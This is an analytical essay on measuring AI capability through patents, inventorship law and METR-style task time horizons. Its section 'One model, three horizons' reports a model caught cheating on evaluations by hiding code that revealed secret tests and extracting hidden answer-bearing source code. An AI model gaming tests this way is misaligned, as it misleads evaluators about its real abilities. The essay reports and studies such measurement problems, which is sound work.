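Courts did not change course in 2026. The Japan News' *AI Can't Be Listed as Inventor on Patent Applications* (2026) reported that Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal in March. A lower court had said, however, that patents on AI-created inventions needed wider discussion because of their effect on society. The same month, the US Supreme Court declined to hear his separate copyright case over a picture, according to Mondaq's *The Final Word*. In Canada, he has appealed a June 2025 refusal, and Zhang (2026), in *AI Inventor Coming To Canada*, expected the Federal Court to decide during 2026. In September, Singh, Sareen and Joshi, in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, still described the natural-person rule as the law in the United States, the European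 Union and India.

None of these rulings establishes whether DABUS invented anything. In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales quoted Britain's Supreme Court as saying that nobody had investigated this claim, because the patent office had no power to examine it and the courts assumed it was true. The office's barrister had told the Supreme Court that officials would have accepted Thaler's own name without checking if he had given it at the start. Two days after losing in the Supreme Court, Thaler named himself as the inventor on a related application. The office refused it because he had said for years that he did not believe he was the inventor, and he lost again in September 2025, as described in The IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025).

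The US Patent and Trademark Office restated its position in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025). The guidance classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and requires examiners to reject any application that names one as an inventor. The person named must have conceived the invention, meaning they formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan is not enough.

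The guidance replaced a version from February 2024, in which the office applied a test for joint inventors to people working with AI. The test requires each joint inventor, among other things, to make a contribution that is significant relative to the whole invention. The office now applies it only between humans. Rich and Borella (2025) read the revision as a change of emphasis under a new administration, because both versions rest on the same court decisions. The guidance doesn't settle whether someone who reads a finished design off a screen has conceived it. The question may rarely arise, because the office presumes that the inventors named on the form are the real ones.

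### What the register leaves out

If a machine invented something entirely alone, its owner could lawfully do one of two things in most countries, either keep the invention out of the patent system or find a person who could honestly claim to have conceived it. A less scrupulous owner could enter a human name anyway, and the public record would look the same as if that person had done all the work. Even if a foreign application listed a machine as co-inventor, the American one would have to leave the machine out, because the USPTO requires applicants to list only the humans.

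Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, explain why errors of this kind are hard to correct. In most countries, applicants need not disclose how they arrived at an invention, and the people named on the form count as the inventors until someone proves otherwise. A person left off the form can go to court, but an AI cannot. A competitor could still attack the patent by showing that no listed person had invented anything, so lying carries some risk. But it would need evidence from inside the company, and the patent would have to be worth the cost of a lawsuit.

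Even applicants who wanted to disclose an AI's contribution could not always do so accurately. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that when a person and an AI repeatedly redirect each other's work, nobody can reliably say who contributed what. They would name the person who directs the process and puts the invention into practice as the inventor of record, even if the AI supplied the decisive idea. That rule might work for assigning ownership, but it would make the patent register even less useful for measuring machines' ability to invent.

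A patent search would miss a recent experiment with GPT-5. R&D World reports that researchers from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model to a robotic laboratory. Over six months, GPT-5 designed and ran more than 36,000 protein-synthesis experiments and cut costs by 40% compared with the previous benchmark. It proposed a crucial change of reagent before it had access to the paper describing that benchmark. People improved the reagents and made judgement calls that the model could not, and the scientist behind the benchmark called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own. A patent application might have been an interesting test of both inventorship and obviousness, but nobody filed one.

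### When ordinary skill includes AI

Even if testers ignore the register and judge each machine's results themselves, they will have trouble deciding what is obvious. The standard is what an imaginary person of ordinary skill would find obvious, and real people's skill depends on their tools. Around 2000, few control engineers could have run Koza's search, which took specialist knowledge and a great deal of computing. If every control engineer had a program that returned the same controller in an afternoon, it would be reasonable to call that controller obvious.

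US case law already suggests that better tools could make more inventions obvious. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an invention may be obvious if it was one of a limited number of predictable solutions that a skilled person had good reason to try. An engineer who might try ten such solutions by hand in a few weeks might try ten million with an AI and a simulator. It is unsettled how far patent offices will assume that the hypothetical skilled person has such tools, and the USPTO's revised guidance covers only inventorship.

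If they do, whether a machine passes will depend on when it is tested. A system could produce patentable inventions for a year while only one company had it, then stop once competitors bought it, even though it was just as capable. The first company's patents would partly reflect its early access. Fewer inventions could also count as novel, because whatever machines publish becomes prior art for everyone.

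Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, go further and argue that human judgement is failing as the law's measure. They cite a study in which people told AI-generated art from human art only about 58% of the time. This is weak evidence about patents, since guessing who made a picture is a different skill from judging whether a valve design is obvious. They propose replacing human judgement with a statistical test. Software converts each work into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far one set of works lies from another. It shuffles the works between the two sets many times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a gap.

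The method needed only 7 to 20 texts per set to detect many differences, and it could distinguish technical fields by their patent abstracts. It could show that a machine's inventions differ as a group from those of human engineers, but gibberish from a machine would also differ. Mukherjee and Chang leave the legal conclusion to the courts.

A tester could instead fix the date of the imaginary person, much as Genewein and colleagues limited their hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010. The tester would then ask whether a result would have been obvious to an ordinary engineer in, say, 2020, with the tools of that year. Koza's original criterion was similar in that it included inventions from old patents, so the controller was judged by the standard of 1942. But his group used computers, simulators and half a century of control theory, none of which Jones had.

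## What the number of patents measures

A tester can read one patent and judge the invention, but nobody can do that for 10,000 patents a year, so a test based on the total depends on what patent totals measure. Economists have studied this for decades because they have few other records of inventiveness. The standard review, *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990), likens patent data to a mirage in a desert. Three decades later, *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics* (Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho, 2021) still called the uses and limits of these data a core issue.

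Several things have to happen before a patent enters the total. Someone turns an idea into an invention, its owner decides to file an application, and an examiner accepts it. Griliches reduces the process to three equations:

K = R + u

P = aK + v

Z = bK + e

K is new knowledge with economic value, which nobody can observe directly. R is research spending, and u is everything else that affects how much knowledge the spending yields, including luck and researchers' ability. P is the number of patents, a is the number of patents per unit of knowledge, and v is anything that changes the number of patents without changing the knowledge, such as a larger legal department. Z is a result people care about, such as profit, b is the effect of knowledge on Z, and e is everything else that affects Z.

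A more intelligent AI system should get more knowledge from the same resources, but a tester sees only the number of patents, which depends heavily on research spending. Across companies, differences in research spending account for about 90% of the variation in patent numbers. Griliches took this as evidence that patents are a good indicator of how much inventing different companies do. It also means that a very high count mainly suggests high research spending. Within a single company, changes in spending from year to year account for only about 30% of the variation in patent numbers, so a short-term rise in its patents is weak evidence of anything.

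Jacob Schmookler, an early researcher in the field, hoped to use patents as a measure of inventive output that would explain American productivity growth. But patent counts and productivity growth hardly moved together, and he ended up treating patents as a measure of inventive activity, closer to the hours people spend inventing than to the value of what they invent.

### The decision to file

Griliches describes the owner's choice in words that amount to a simple rule. File an application if

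g × V − D > c

where g is the chance that the office grants the patent, V is what the patent would be worth to its owner, D is the harm from publishing the invention, and c is the cost of applying. Only V has much to do with how good the invention is.

AI can lower the cost of a patent application even if it invents nothing. In a survey of American patent owners, the economist Frederic Scherer found that the number of patents worth more than a given sum was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that sum. If the same pattern held for unpatented inventions, and publishing them did no harm, cutting the cost of an application to a tenth would multiply filings by about 3.2 (the square root of 10). The additional applications would all be for inventions that were previously not worth patenting.

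Many good inventions never enter the count because a patent requires disclosure. A company that can hide a manufacturing process inside its factory may prefer to keep it secret. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed American industrial laboratories and found that most relied more on secrecy and on reaching the market first than on patents. Companies also filed patents for reasons that had little to do with the invention itself, such as blocking a rival's product or having something to trade in licensing negotiations.

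AI companies differ widely in how much they patent. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, counts patent families, each of which groups the filings for one invention in different countries. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had 2,985 generative AI families published between 2014 and 2025, more than any other owner. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 35 patent filings in late 2025. The units differ slightly, but ranking the two companies' AI research by these numbers would put SoftBank far ahead. WIPO attributes OpenAI's low number to its reliance on trade secrets and speed.

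The number of patents per research dollar also varies by industry. Griliches found that drug companies rated patent protection more highly than any other industry, yet received far fewer patents per research dollar than paper companies. Strong protection had also encouraged drug companies to spend more on research, which held the ratio down. Makers of screws, nuts and bolts had a high ratio because they did very little formal research but occasionally patented something. An AI system that worked on fasteners might therefore receive more patents per research dollar than one that discovered medicines.

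### The examiner as part of the instrument

Different patent offices would grant different numbers of patents from the same applications. In the figures Griliches collected, mostly from before 1980, France granted over 90% of applications, Britain about 80% and Germany 35%. The American rate rose from 58% in 1965 to 72% in 1967, probably too quickly to be explained by better inventions.

The number of patents granted also depends on the number of examiners. American patent grants fell during the 1970s, although total applications hardly did. Griliches traced the decline to the patent office, which had lost staff and in 1979 had no budget to print the patents it had approved. Some people had taken the decline as a sign that the country was running out of ideas. From 1925 to 1987, a 1% increase in the number of examiners was associated with an increase of roughly 1% in grants. An office can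 grant only as many patents as its examiners can process, so in practice the count has a ceiling.

Faster examination may soon raise the number of patents granted even if inventors produce nothing extra. In April 2026 the USPTO announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, its examiners were issuing more first decisions in the fiscal year than it was receiving new applications (USPTO, 2026). The backlog of unexamined applications had fallen from 837,928 in January 2025 to 776,995, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Celebrates Progress on Backlog of Applications* (2026). The office is also hiring examiners, and its announcement mentions new AI tools that could speed up their decisions.

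Examination also makes the count out of date. The office's director testified that in February 2026 the average application took 27.9 months from filing to a final outcome (Squires, 2026). A typical patent granted that month would have been filed in late 2023, so counting grants would be of little use for assessing an AI system released in 2026. Applications could be counted sooner, but the count would include those that examiners later reject.

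### A few patents hold most of the value

A patent count gives every patent the same weight, though most are worth very little. In 1957 researchers surveyed the owners of a random sample of American patents. Among patents in use that had made money, and whose owners gave a figure, the average gain was $577,000 and the median was about $25,000. Including patents that had made nothing, lost money or not yet been used lowered the average to about $112,000 and the median to around zero.

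Renewal decisions provide evidence of patents' value that does not depend on owners' estimates. In many countries, an owner must pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force. European owners let about half of their patents lapse within ten years, although the fees were low, and kept only about 10% to the end of the legal term. Mark Schankerman and Ariel Pakes estimated from such decisions that between 5% and 10% of patents accounted for half the total value of patent rights.

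Griliches calculated what this does to the count. Suppose that the number of patents a company receives varies by chance around an average, and that each patent's value is an independent draw from the same distribution. The share of the variation in total value that the count can explain is then

1 ÷ (1 + T²)

where T is the standard deviation of patent values divided by their mean. Estimates of T ran from 2 to 3.6. At 3.6 the count explains only about 7% of the variation in value, and at 2 it explains 20%. The rest depends on whether a company happened to own one of the few very valuable patents. This is a statement about year-to-year luck within a company, and the count does better at separating a large research laboratory from a small one. But a system that made one invention as important as the transistor, and nothing else, would have a count of one.

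### What cheap drafting has done so far

The clearest evidence of AI's effect on filings comes from Australia, where applicants can reserve a date for 12 months by filing a provisional application, which the patent office does not examine for novelty or inventiveness. IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026) records a 58.1% rise in provisional filings, from 4,343 in 2024 to 6,867 in 2025. The share of applicants who filed without a patent attorney rose from 27% to 52%. The office calls the pattern consistent with cheaper drafting through AI and other digital tools. Mark Summerfield, a patent specialist, wrote in Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025) that he could think of no plausible explanation other than AI for a sudden jump after years of stable numbers.

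Nuwey, a company registered on 12 December, filed more Australian provisional applications in 2025 than anyone else. Patentology's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI and Continued Decline* (2026) records that it filed 158 before the end of the year, all naming the same human inventor. The University of New South Wales's commercial arm filed 60 in the whole year. At A$100 each, Nuwey's applications cost A$15,800 in fees.

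Standard applications, which the office does examine, fell by 0.4% over the same year. They may rise later as applicants follow up on their provisional filings, but in 2017 Summerfield found that over 90% of self-filed provisional applications went no further. Mondaq reports that the total was still more than 6% below the 2005 figure. So far the Australian data show a large increase in attempts to patent things, but they don't yet show whether the number of inventive applications has risen.

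Large companies may be using the same tools. SoftBank filed the applications for nearly all of its 2,985 generative-AI patent families in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that in June of that year SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders he had come up with over 600 inventions since October and described developing ideas with ChatGPT. AI therefore probably contributed to SoftBank's total, but Son's account doesn't establish how many of the families began with an idea from AI, or how many AI drafted.

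A better-known claim about AI and patents turned out to be unreliable. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released a preprint about an AI tool at an American company with over 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams using the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it. The paper attracted wide attention before any journal had accepted it. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025) that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. The 39% figure is therefore not evidence about whether AI raises patenting.

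### 100,000 applications against 50 inventions

Suppose a company uses AI to write 100,000 patent applications for shallow variations on known products, and examiners grant 5,000 of them. In the same period, a research laboratory files 75 applications and receives 50 patents, all of them important. These figures and the others below are invented.

| Measure | Filing company | Laboratory |
|---|---:|---:|
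| Applications | 100,000 | 75 |
| Patents granted | 5,000 | 50 |
| Citations from the owner's other patents | 100,000 | 100 |
| Citations from other owners' patents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total value of the patents to their owner | $10 million | $250 million |

The filing company is granted 100 times as many patents as the laboratory, but the laboratory's patents are together worth 25 times as much. The company's total is about 70% of the number Samsung received from the US patent office in 2025. The company could reach that total without inventing anything if examiners wrongly accepted one shallow application in twenty.

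Fees would normally discourage such a plan. At $2,000 per application, the company would spend $200 million on 100,000 applications to obtain patents worth $10 million. The plan would make sense only if the number of patents had become a target, as in Goodhart's law. The applications would also add about 13% to the current American backlog and delay all others, including the laboratory's.

Economists correct for the unequal value of patents in several ways. The oldest is to weight each patent by how often later patents cite it. In a study of CT scanners, Manuel Trajtenberg found that the weighted count followed the benefit to users more closely, while the plain count followed research spending. Griliches notes that examiners supply most patent citations, so these are harder to manipulate than citations in scientific papers. But the filing company could still have each of its 5,000 patents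 cite 20 of the others and collect 100,000 citations. Excluding citations between patents with the same owner would put the laboratory ahead, but only by 2 to 1 in this example. Citations also take years to accumulate, and a machine's invention might go uncited if nobody else understood it well enough to build on it.

*Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) uses the stock market instead. It estimates a patent's value in dollars from how much the company's share price moves, compared with the market as a whole, in the days after the patent is granted. Investors have money at stake, so they have reason to ignore worthless patents. But when a company receives several patents on the same day, the method divides the value equally among them. The US office issues patents once a week, so a company receiving 5,000 a year would get about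 96 each time. If one important patent were granted alongside 96 shallow ones, the method would give it about 1% of its own value and spread the rest over the others. The company's total could still be roughly right, but the method could no longer tell which inventions mattered. It also gives no value to the patents of a laboratory without publicly traded shares.

Another way to find important patents is to compare their wording. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, look for patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, on the theory that a breakthrough introduces new terms that others then adopt. This method works for periods with poor citation records and doesn't require a share price. It is probably the most vulnerable of these corrections to machine-written applications, because AI has made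 patent text so easy to produce. Shomee, Maity and Medya (2025), in *PATENTWRITER*, gave language models, including GPT-4, only the first claim of a patent and found that they could write accurate abstracts in the right style. A company could have a model describe a familiar hinge in unfamiliar words, then file hundreds of later applications that use the same vocabulary. The first hinge patent would look like a breakthrough unless the analyst excluded the company's other patents from the comparison.

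Corrections based on repeated payments should be more reliable, because cheap drafting does not remove the official fees in each country or the later renewal fees. WIPO treats filing in two or more countries as a sign that an owner expects commercial value, and only about 9% of the generative-AI patent families published in 2025 met that standard. However, a rich company could still pay the fees for publicity, and Chinese companies file mostly at home regardless of the quality of their inventions. The payments also reflect a patent's value to its owner, which may be zero for an ingenious invention with no market.

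### When ideas become harder to find

A flat count can also conceal an increase in ability. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the rate of technical progress divided by the number of researchers working on it. It estimates that keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

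Suppose that patentable inventions become twice as hard to make every 13 years. A laboratory that receives 50 patents a year now, and still receives 50 a year in 13 years with the same staff and budget, would have become twice as good at inventing. Patent law makes something like this plausible, because an invention must be new and non-obvious compared with the prior art, which keeps growing. A highly capable AI system might therefore do excellent work in a crowded field without its yearly patent count rising.

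How much harder ideas have become to find depends on how one measures progress. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. If progress is measured by the number of transistors added, researchers have become vastly more productive. Thirty years earlier, Griliches suggested that patents per research dollar might have fallen partly because companies were patenting only their better inventions. Between 1965 and 1975, patents per scientist fell sharply in Britain and Germany, but the average patent became more valuable, so the estimated value of patent rights per scientist hardly changed.

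An AI company could use either argument to excuse a disappointing patent count. To test the excuse, someone would have to give people and the AI the same problems at the same time, so that any increase in difficulty affected both.

### The best case for counting

Griliches knew about all these weaknesses except the ones AI has introduced, and he still concluded that no other source came close to patents in the amount and detail of its data. His American series runs from 1880. Each patent gives its date, its owner and a description that anyone can read, so researchers can recheck a suspicious total. An examiner outside the company has also reviewed the invention and could have rejected it. Few other measures of an AI system's achievements offer both a century of human results for comparison and a check that the system's developer does not control.

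A more informative test would keep the outside examination but compare groups instead of counting total patents. A company could randomly assign similar research problems to teams with an AI system, teams without it, and the system working alone, giving each the same budget. Attorneys who did not know which group produced each invention would write the applications and file them in several strict patent offices. Because the law requires human inventors, the company would need its own record of what the AI contributed. It would publish the numbers of applications and grants, along with the computing power and working hours used. The main result would be the value of each group's best few patents, judged by renewals and by citations from unrelated owners.

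Such a test would cover only the fields the company chose, and it would be slow. The first US renewal fee is due three and a half years after a patent is granted, so at current examination speeds the first renewal results would arrive almost six years after filing.

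## Finishing complex tasks faster than people

Testers can time an AI system and human experts on the same complex task, which avoids waiting years for patent renewal fees. If the system finishes far sooner, they count that as a sign of superhuman intelligence. But "faster" can refer to three quantities. Working speed is how quickly the system completes a task it can do. Task length is how long a job it can finish, usually stated in the hours a skilled person would need. The overall speed-up is how much sooner someone has a usable result, once people have done their share of the work.

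Suppose an AI agent writes a program in 10 minutes that would take a programmer two hours. Its working speed is 12 times the programmer's, but its task length may still be only two hours if it fails at most longer programs. If the programmer then spends 80 minutes finding and fixing its mistakes, the job takes 90 minutes instead of 120, an overall speed-up of about 1.3. Articles could correctly report either that this agent is 12 times as fast as a person or that it saves a quarter of the time.

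### Beating experts who have time t

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, defined AGI by task length in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts have a time t for each task. A one-second AGI has to beat them at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI has to beat them at exams, short articles and most legal opinions, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing a new operating system. A one-year AGI has to beat them at "basically everything". Some projects take people much longer, but Ngo thinks people can almost always divide them into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. A commenter objected that learning surgery or higher mathematics takes more than a year, and that a system unable to learn new professions would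 still leave work for people.

This definition sets a time limit only for the humans. In the discussion under the post, Ngo said the whole point was to compare what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. A one-hour AGI could therefore spend a week on each task and still qualify. He also disregarded how many copies of the AI are running, because he expected that a system able to do a task at all would nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

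Another commenter argued from his own work that the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. He had spent a month or two researching a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and by the end could answer in a second questions about it that no AI could answer. Ngo replied that the one-month task was doing the research, and that it would be unfair to question the machine on exactly what this expert had just studied. The commenter accepted that, but said that summarising a 10,000-page book also takes a month. He expected machines to manage the summary soon, but thought language models might never be able to do the lidar research.

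Ngo adds a second number for superhuman systems. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. By superintelligence he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat all of humanity working together for a year. Google DeepMind's description of ASI uses a smaller group and a longer period, but it also requires the machine to finish in a tenth of the time. Ngo's definition has no such condition, so a superintelligence in his sense could in principle be slow.

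### How METR measures a time horizon

Ngo gave no procedure for finding a system's t. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has one for a narrower quantity, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describe the steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can mark.
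2. It pays skilled people to do them as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it relies on estimates or on the times of people who were checking the task.
3. The AI model attempts each task several times, currently six.
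4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten hours to twenty.
5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ˢ)

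where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, H is the 50% horizon and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half. Success reaches 80% where (t ÷ H)ˢ is a quarter. If s is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if s is 0.6 it is about a tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours when METR first measured it in late 2025, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. Anyone who needs work to be right four times out of five should look at the 27 minutes.

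The horizon formula doesn't include the time the model takes, so two models that succeed equally often have the same horizon even if one takes a minute per task and the other takes an hour. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish exact times because they vary so much with the setup and the company running the model. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model can work alone for 16 hours.

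The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original scale. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people who were timed have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and an engineer who already knew the project would probably need less time. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, which involves other people and results that a program can't score. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when a person judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

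### Too few long tasks

In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models were close to the maximum score. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.

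The curve's midpoint depends on tasks a model sometimes fails, so when a model succeeds at nearly everything, a handful of long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve determine the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one fitting error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Its figures come from The Information. A 40-hour week is about 22 times o3's horizon.

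The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a week-long horizon on checkable software tasks is therefore far from being a one-week AGI in Ngo's sense, which would have to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks.

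Human timings add uncertainty because people take different amounts of time and METR has few attempts at each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR also leaves out failed human attempts. Accounting for them increases the estimated human time for the tasks and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than any single value on it, unless stronger people happened to do the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

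Horizons on real work appear to be much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. With a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the formula above predicts about 76% on a six-hour task. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons and finds that the estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to the selection of tasks that a program can grade. That probably explains much of it, but he compares extrapolated values with company data on different tasks, so the exact multiples deserve little weight.

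### One model, three horizons

The horizon METR measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it scored cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. It caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

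| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks and describes the lowest figure as roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a slightly larger ratio than the one between the week-long horizons of November and o3's horizon.

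The standard rule makes sense for an employer, who would not pay for a program that only appears to work. But it may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks it most needed, and the top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three results a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors.

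### Measured speed-ups

Direct measurements of speed avoid the curve, but how to interpret each one depends on the test's conditions. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. A Claude model made it run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures measure how fast the finished code runs, so they don't show that the model worked 13 or 52 times as fast as a person. Anthropic would have to time both reaching the same improvement to compare their working speeds. It would also need to know how far a good engineer gets in a month to show that the result was beyond people.

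Another well-known case is the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Genewein and colleagues list this port of a 500,000-line codebase among the feats of current AI. AI agents completed it in 11 days. A team of people would almost certainly have needed far longer, but no team did the same port for comparison, so the speed-up is a guess. The job also suited AI unusually well, because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do and many agents could translate different files at the same time.

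Randomised trials have found much smaller effects. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. These developers already knew their code, so AI could help them less than it would help the newcomers whose times METR uses to set its time horizons. The AI tools they used are also now well out of date.

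METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested instead that AI saved developers time, but the result was inconclusive. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. By then many developers were unwilling to do some tasks without AI and left those tasks out of the experiment. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the true benefit was likely to be larger. Such comparisons become harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer developers are willing to work without them.

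Speed-ups are also smaller for a whole organisation than for individuals. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, employees put their own speed-up from the latest model at up to 12 times. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI.

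Both figures could be true. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and changed nothing else, the whole would take about half the original time (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50). Even doing that 55% instantly would raise the overall speed-up only from about 2 times to about 2.2 times, because the other 45% would take as long as before.

Outsiders can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. thezvi accepts the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and its pace otherwise didn't change. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

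### The cost of checking

Mistakes account for much of the gap between how fast agents work and how much they speed up a task overall. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain errors that take people substantial effort to correct. Someone therefore has to check all of the work, including the parts that turn out to be right.

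Suppose a job takes a person eight hours. An AI agent attempts it in half an hour, and the person spends an hour checking the result. If it is wrong, they throw it away and do the job by hand. The average time is then

T = 0.5 + 1 + (1 − p) × 8

where p is the agent's chance of success. The table gives the result for several values of p, including OpenAI's 13% and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

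| Agent's success rate | Average hours for the job | Overall speed-up |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 13% | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| 35% | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 5.3 |

The agent works 16 times as fast as the person at every success rate. Using it adds time overall at 13% success and breaks even at just under 19%. At 50%, the success rate normally used for time horizons, it saves less than a third of the time. Making the agent infinitely fast at that rate would cut the average time from 5.5 hours to 5. Raising its success rate to 90%, while it still took half an hour, would cut the average to 2.3 hours.

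Retrying a task after a model fails can take more time than it saves. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a second one would take 1.5 hours and save four on average. But GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon were not independent. Suppose, as with GPT-5, that a model always succeeds at a third of the tasks, always fails at a third, and has an even chance at the rest. After one failure, the task is probably one the model always fails, and a second attempt has only a one in six chance of success. That attempt would take 1.5 hours and save 1.3 on average, so the person should start on the job by hand.

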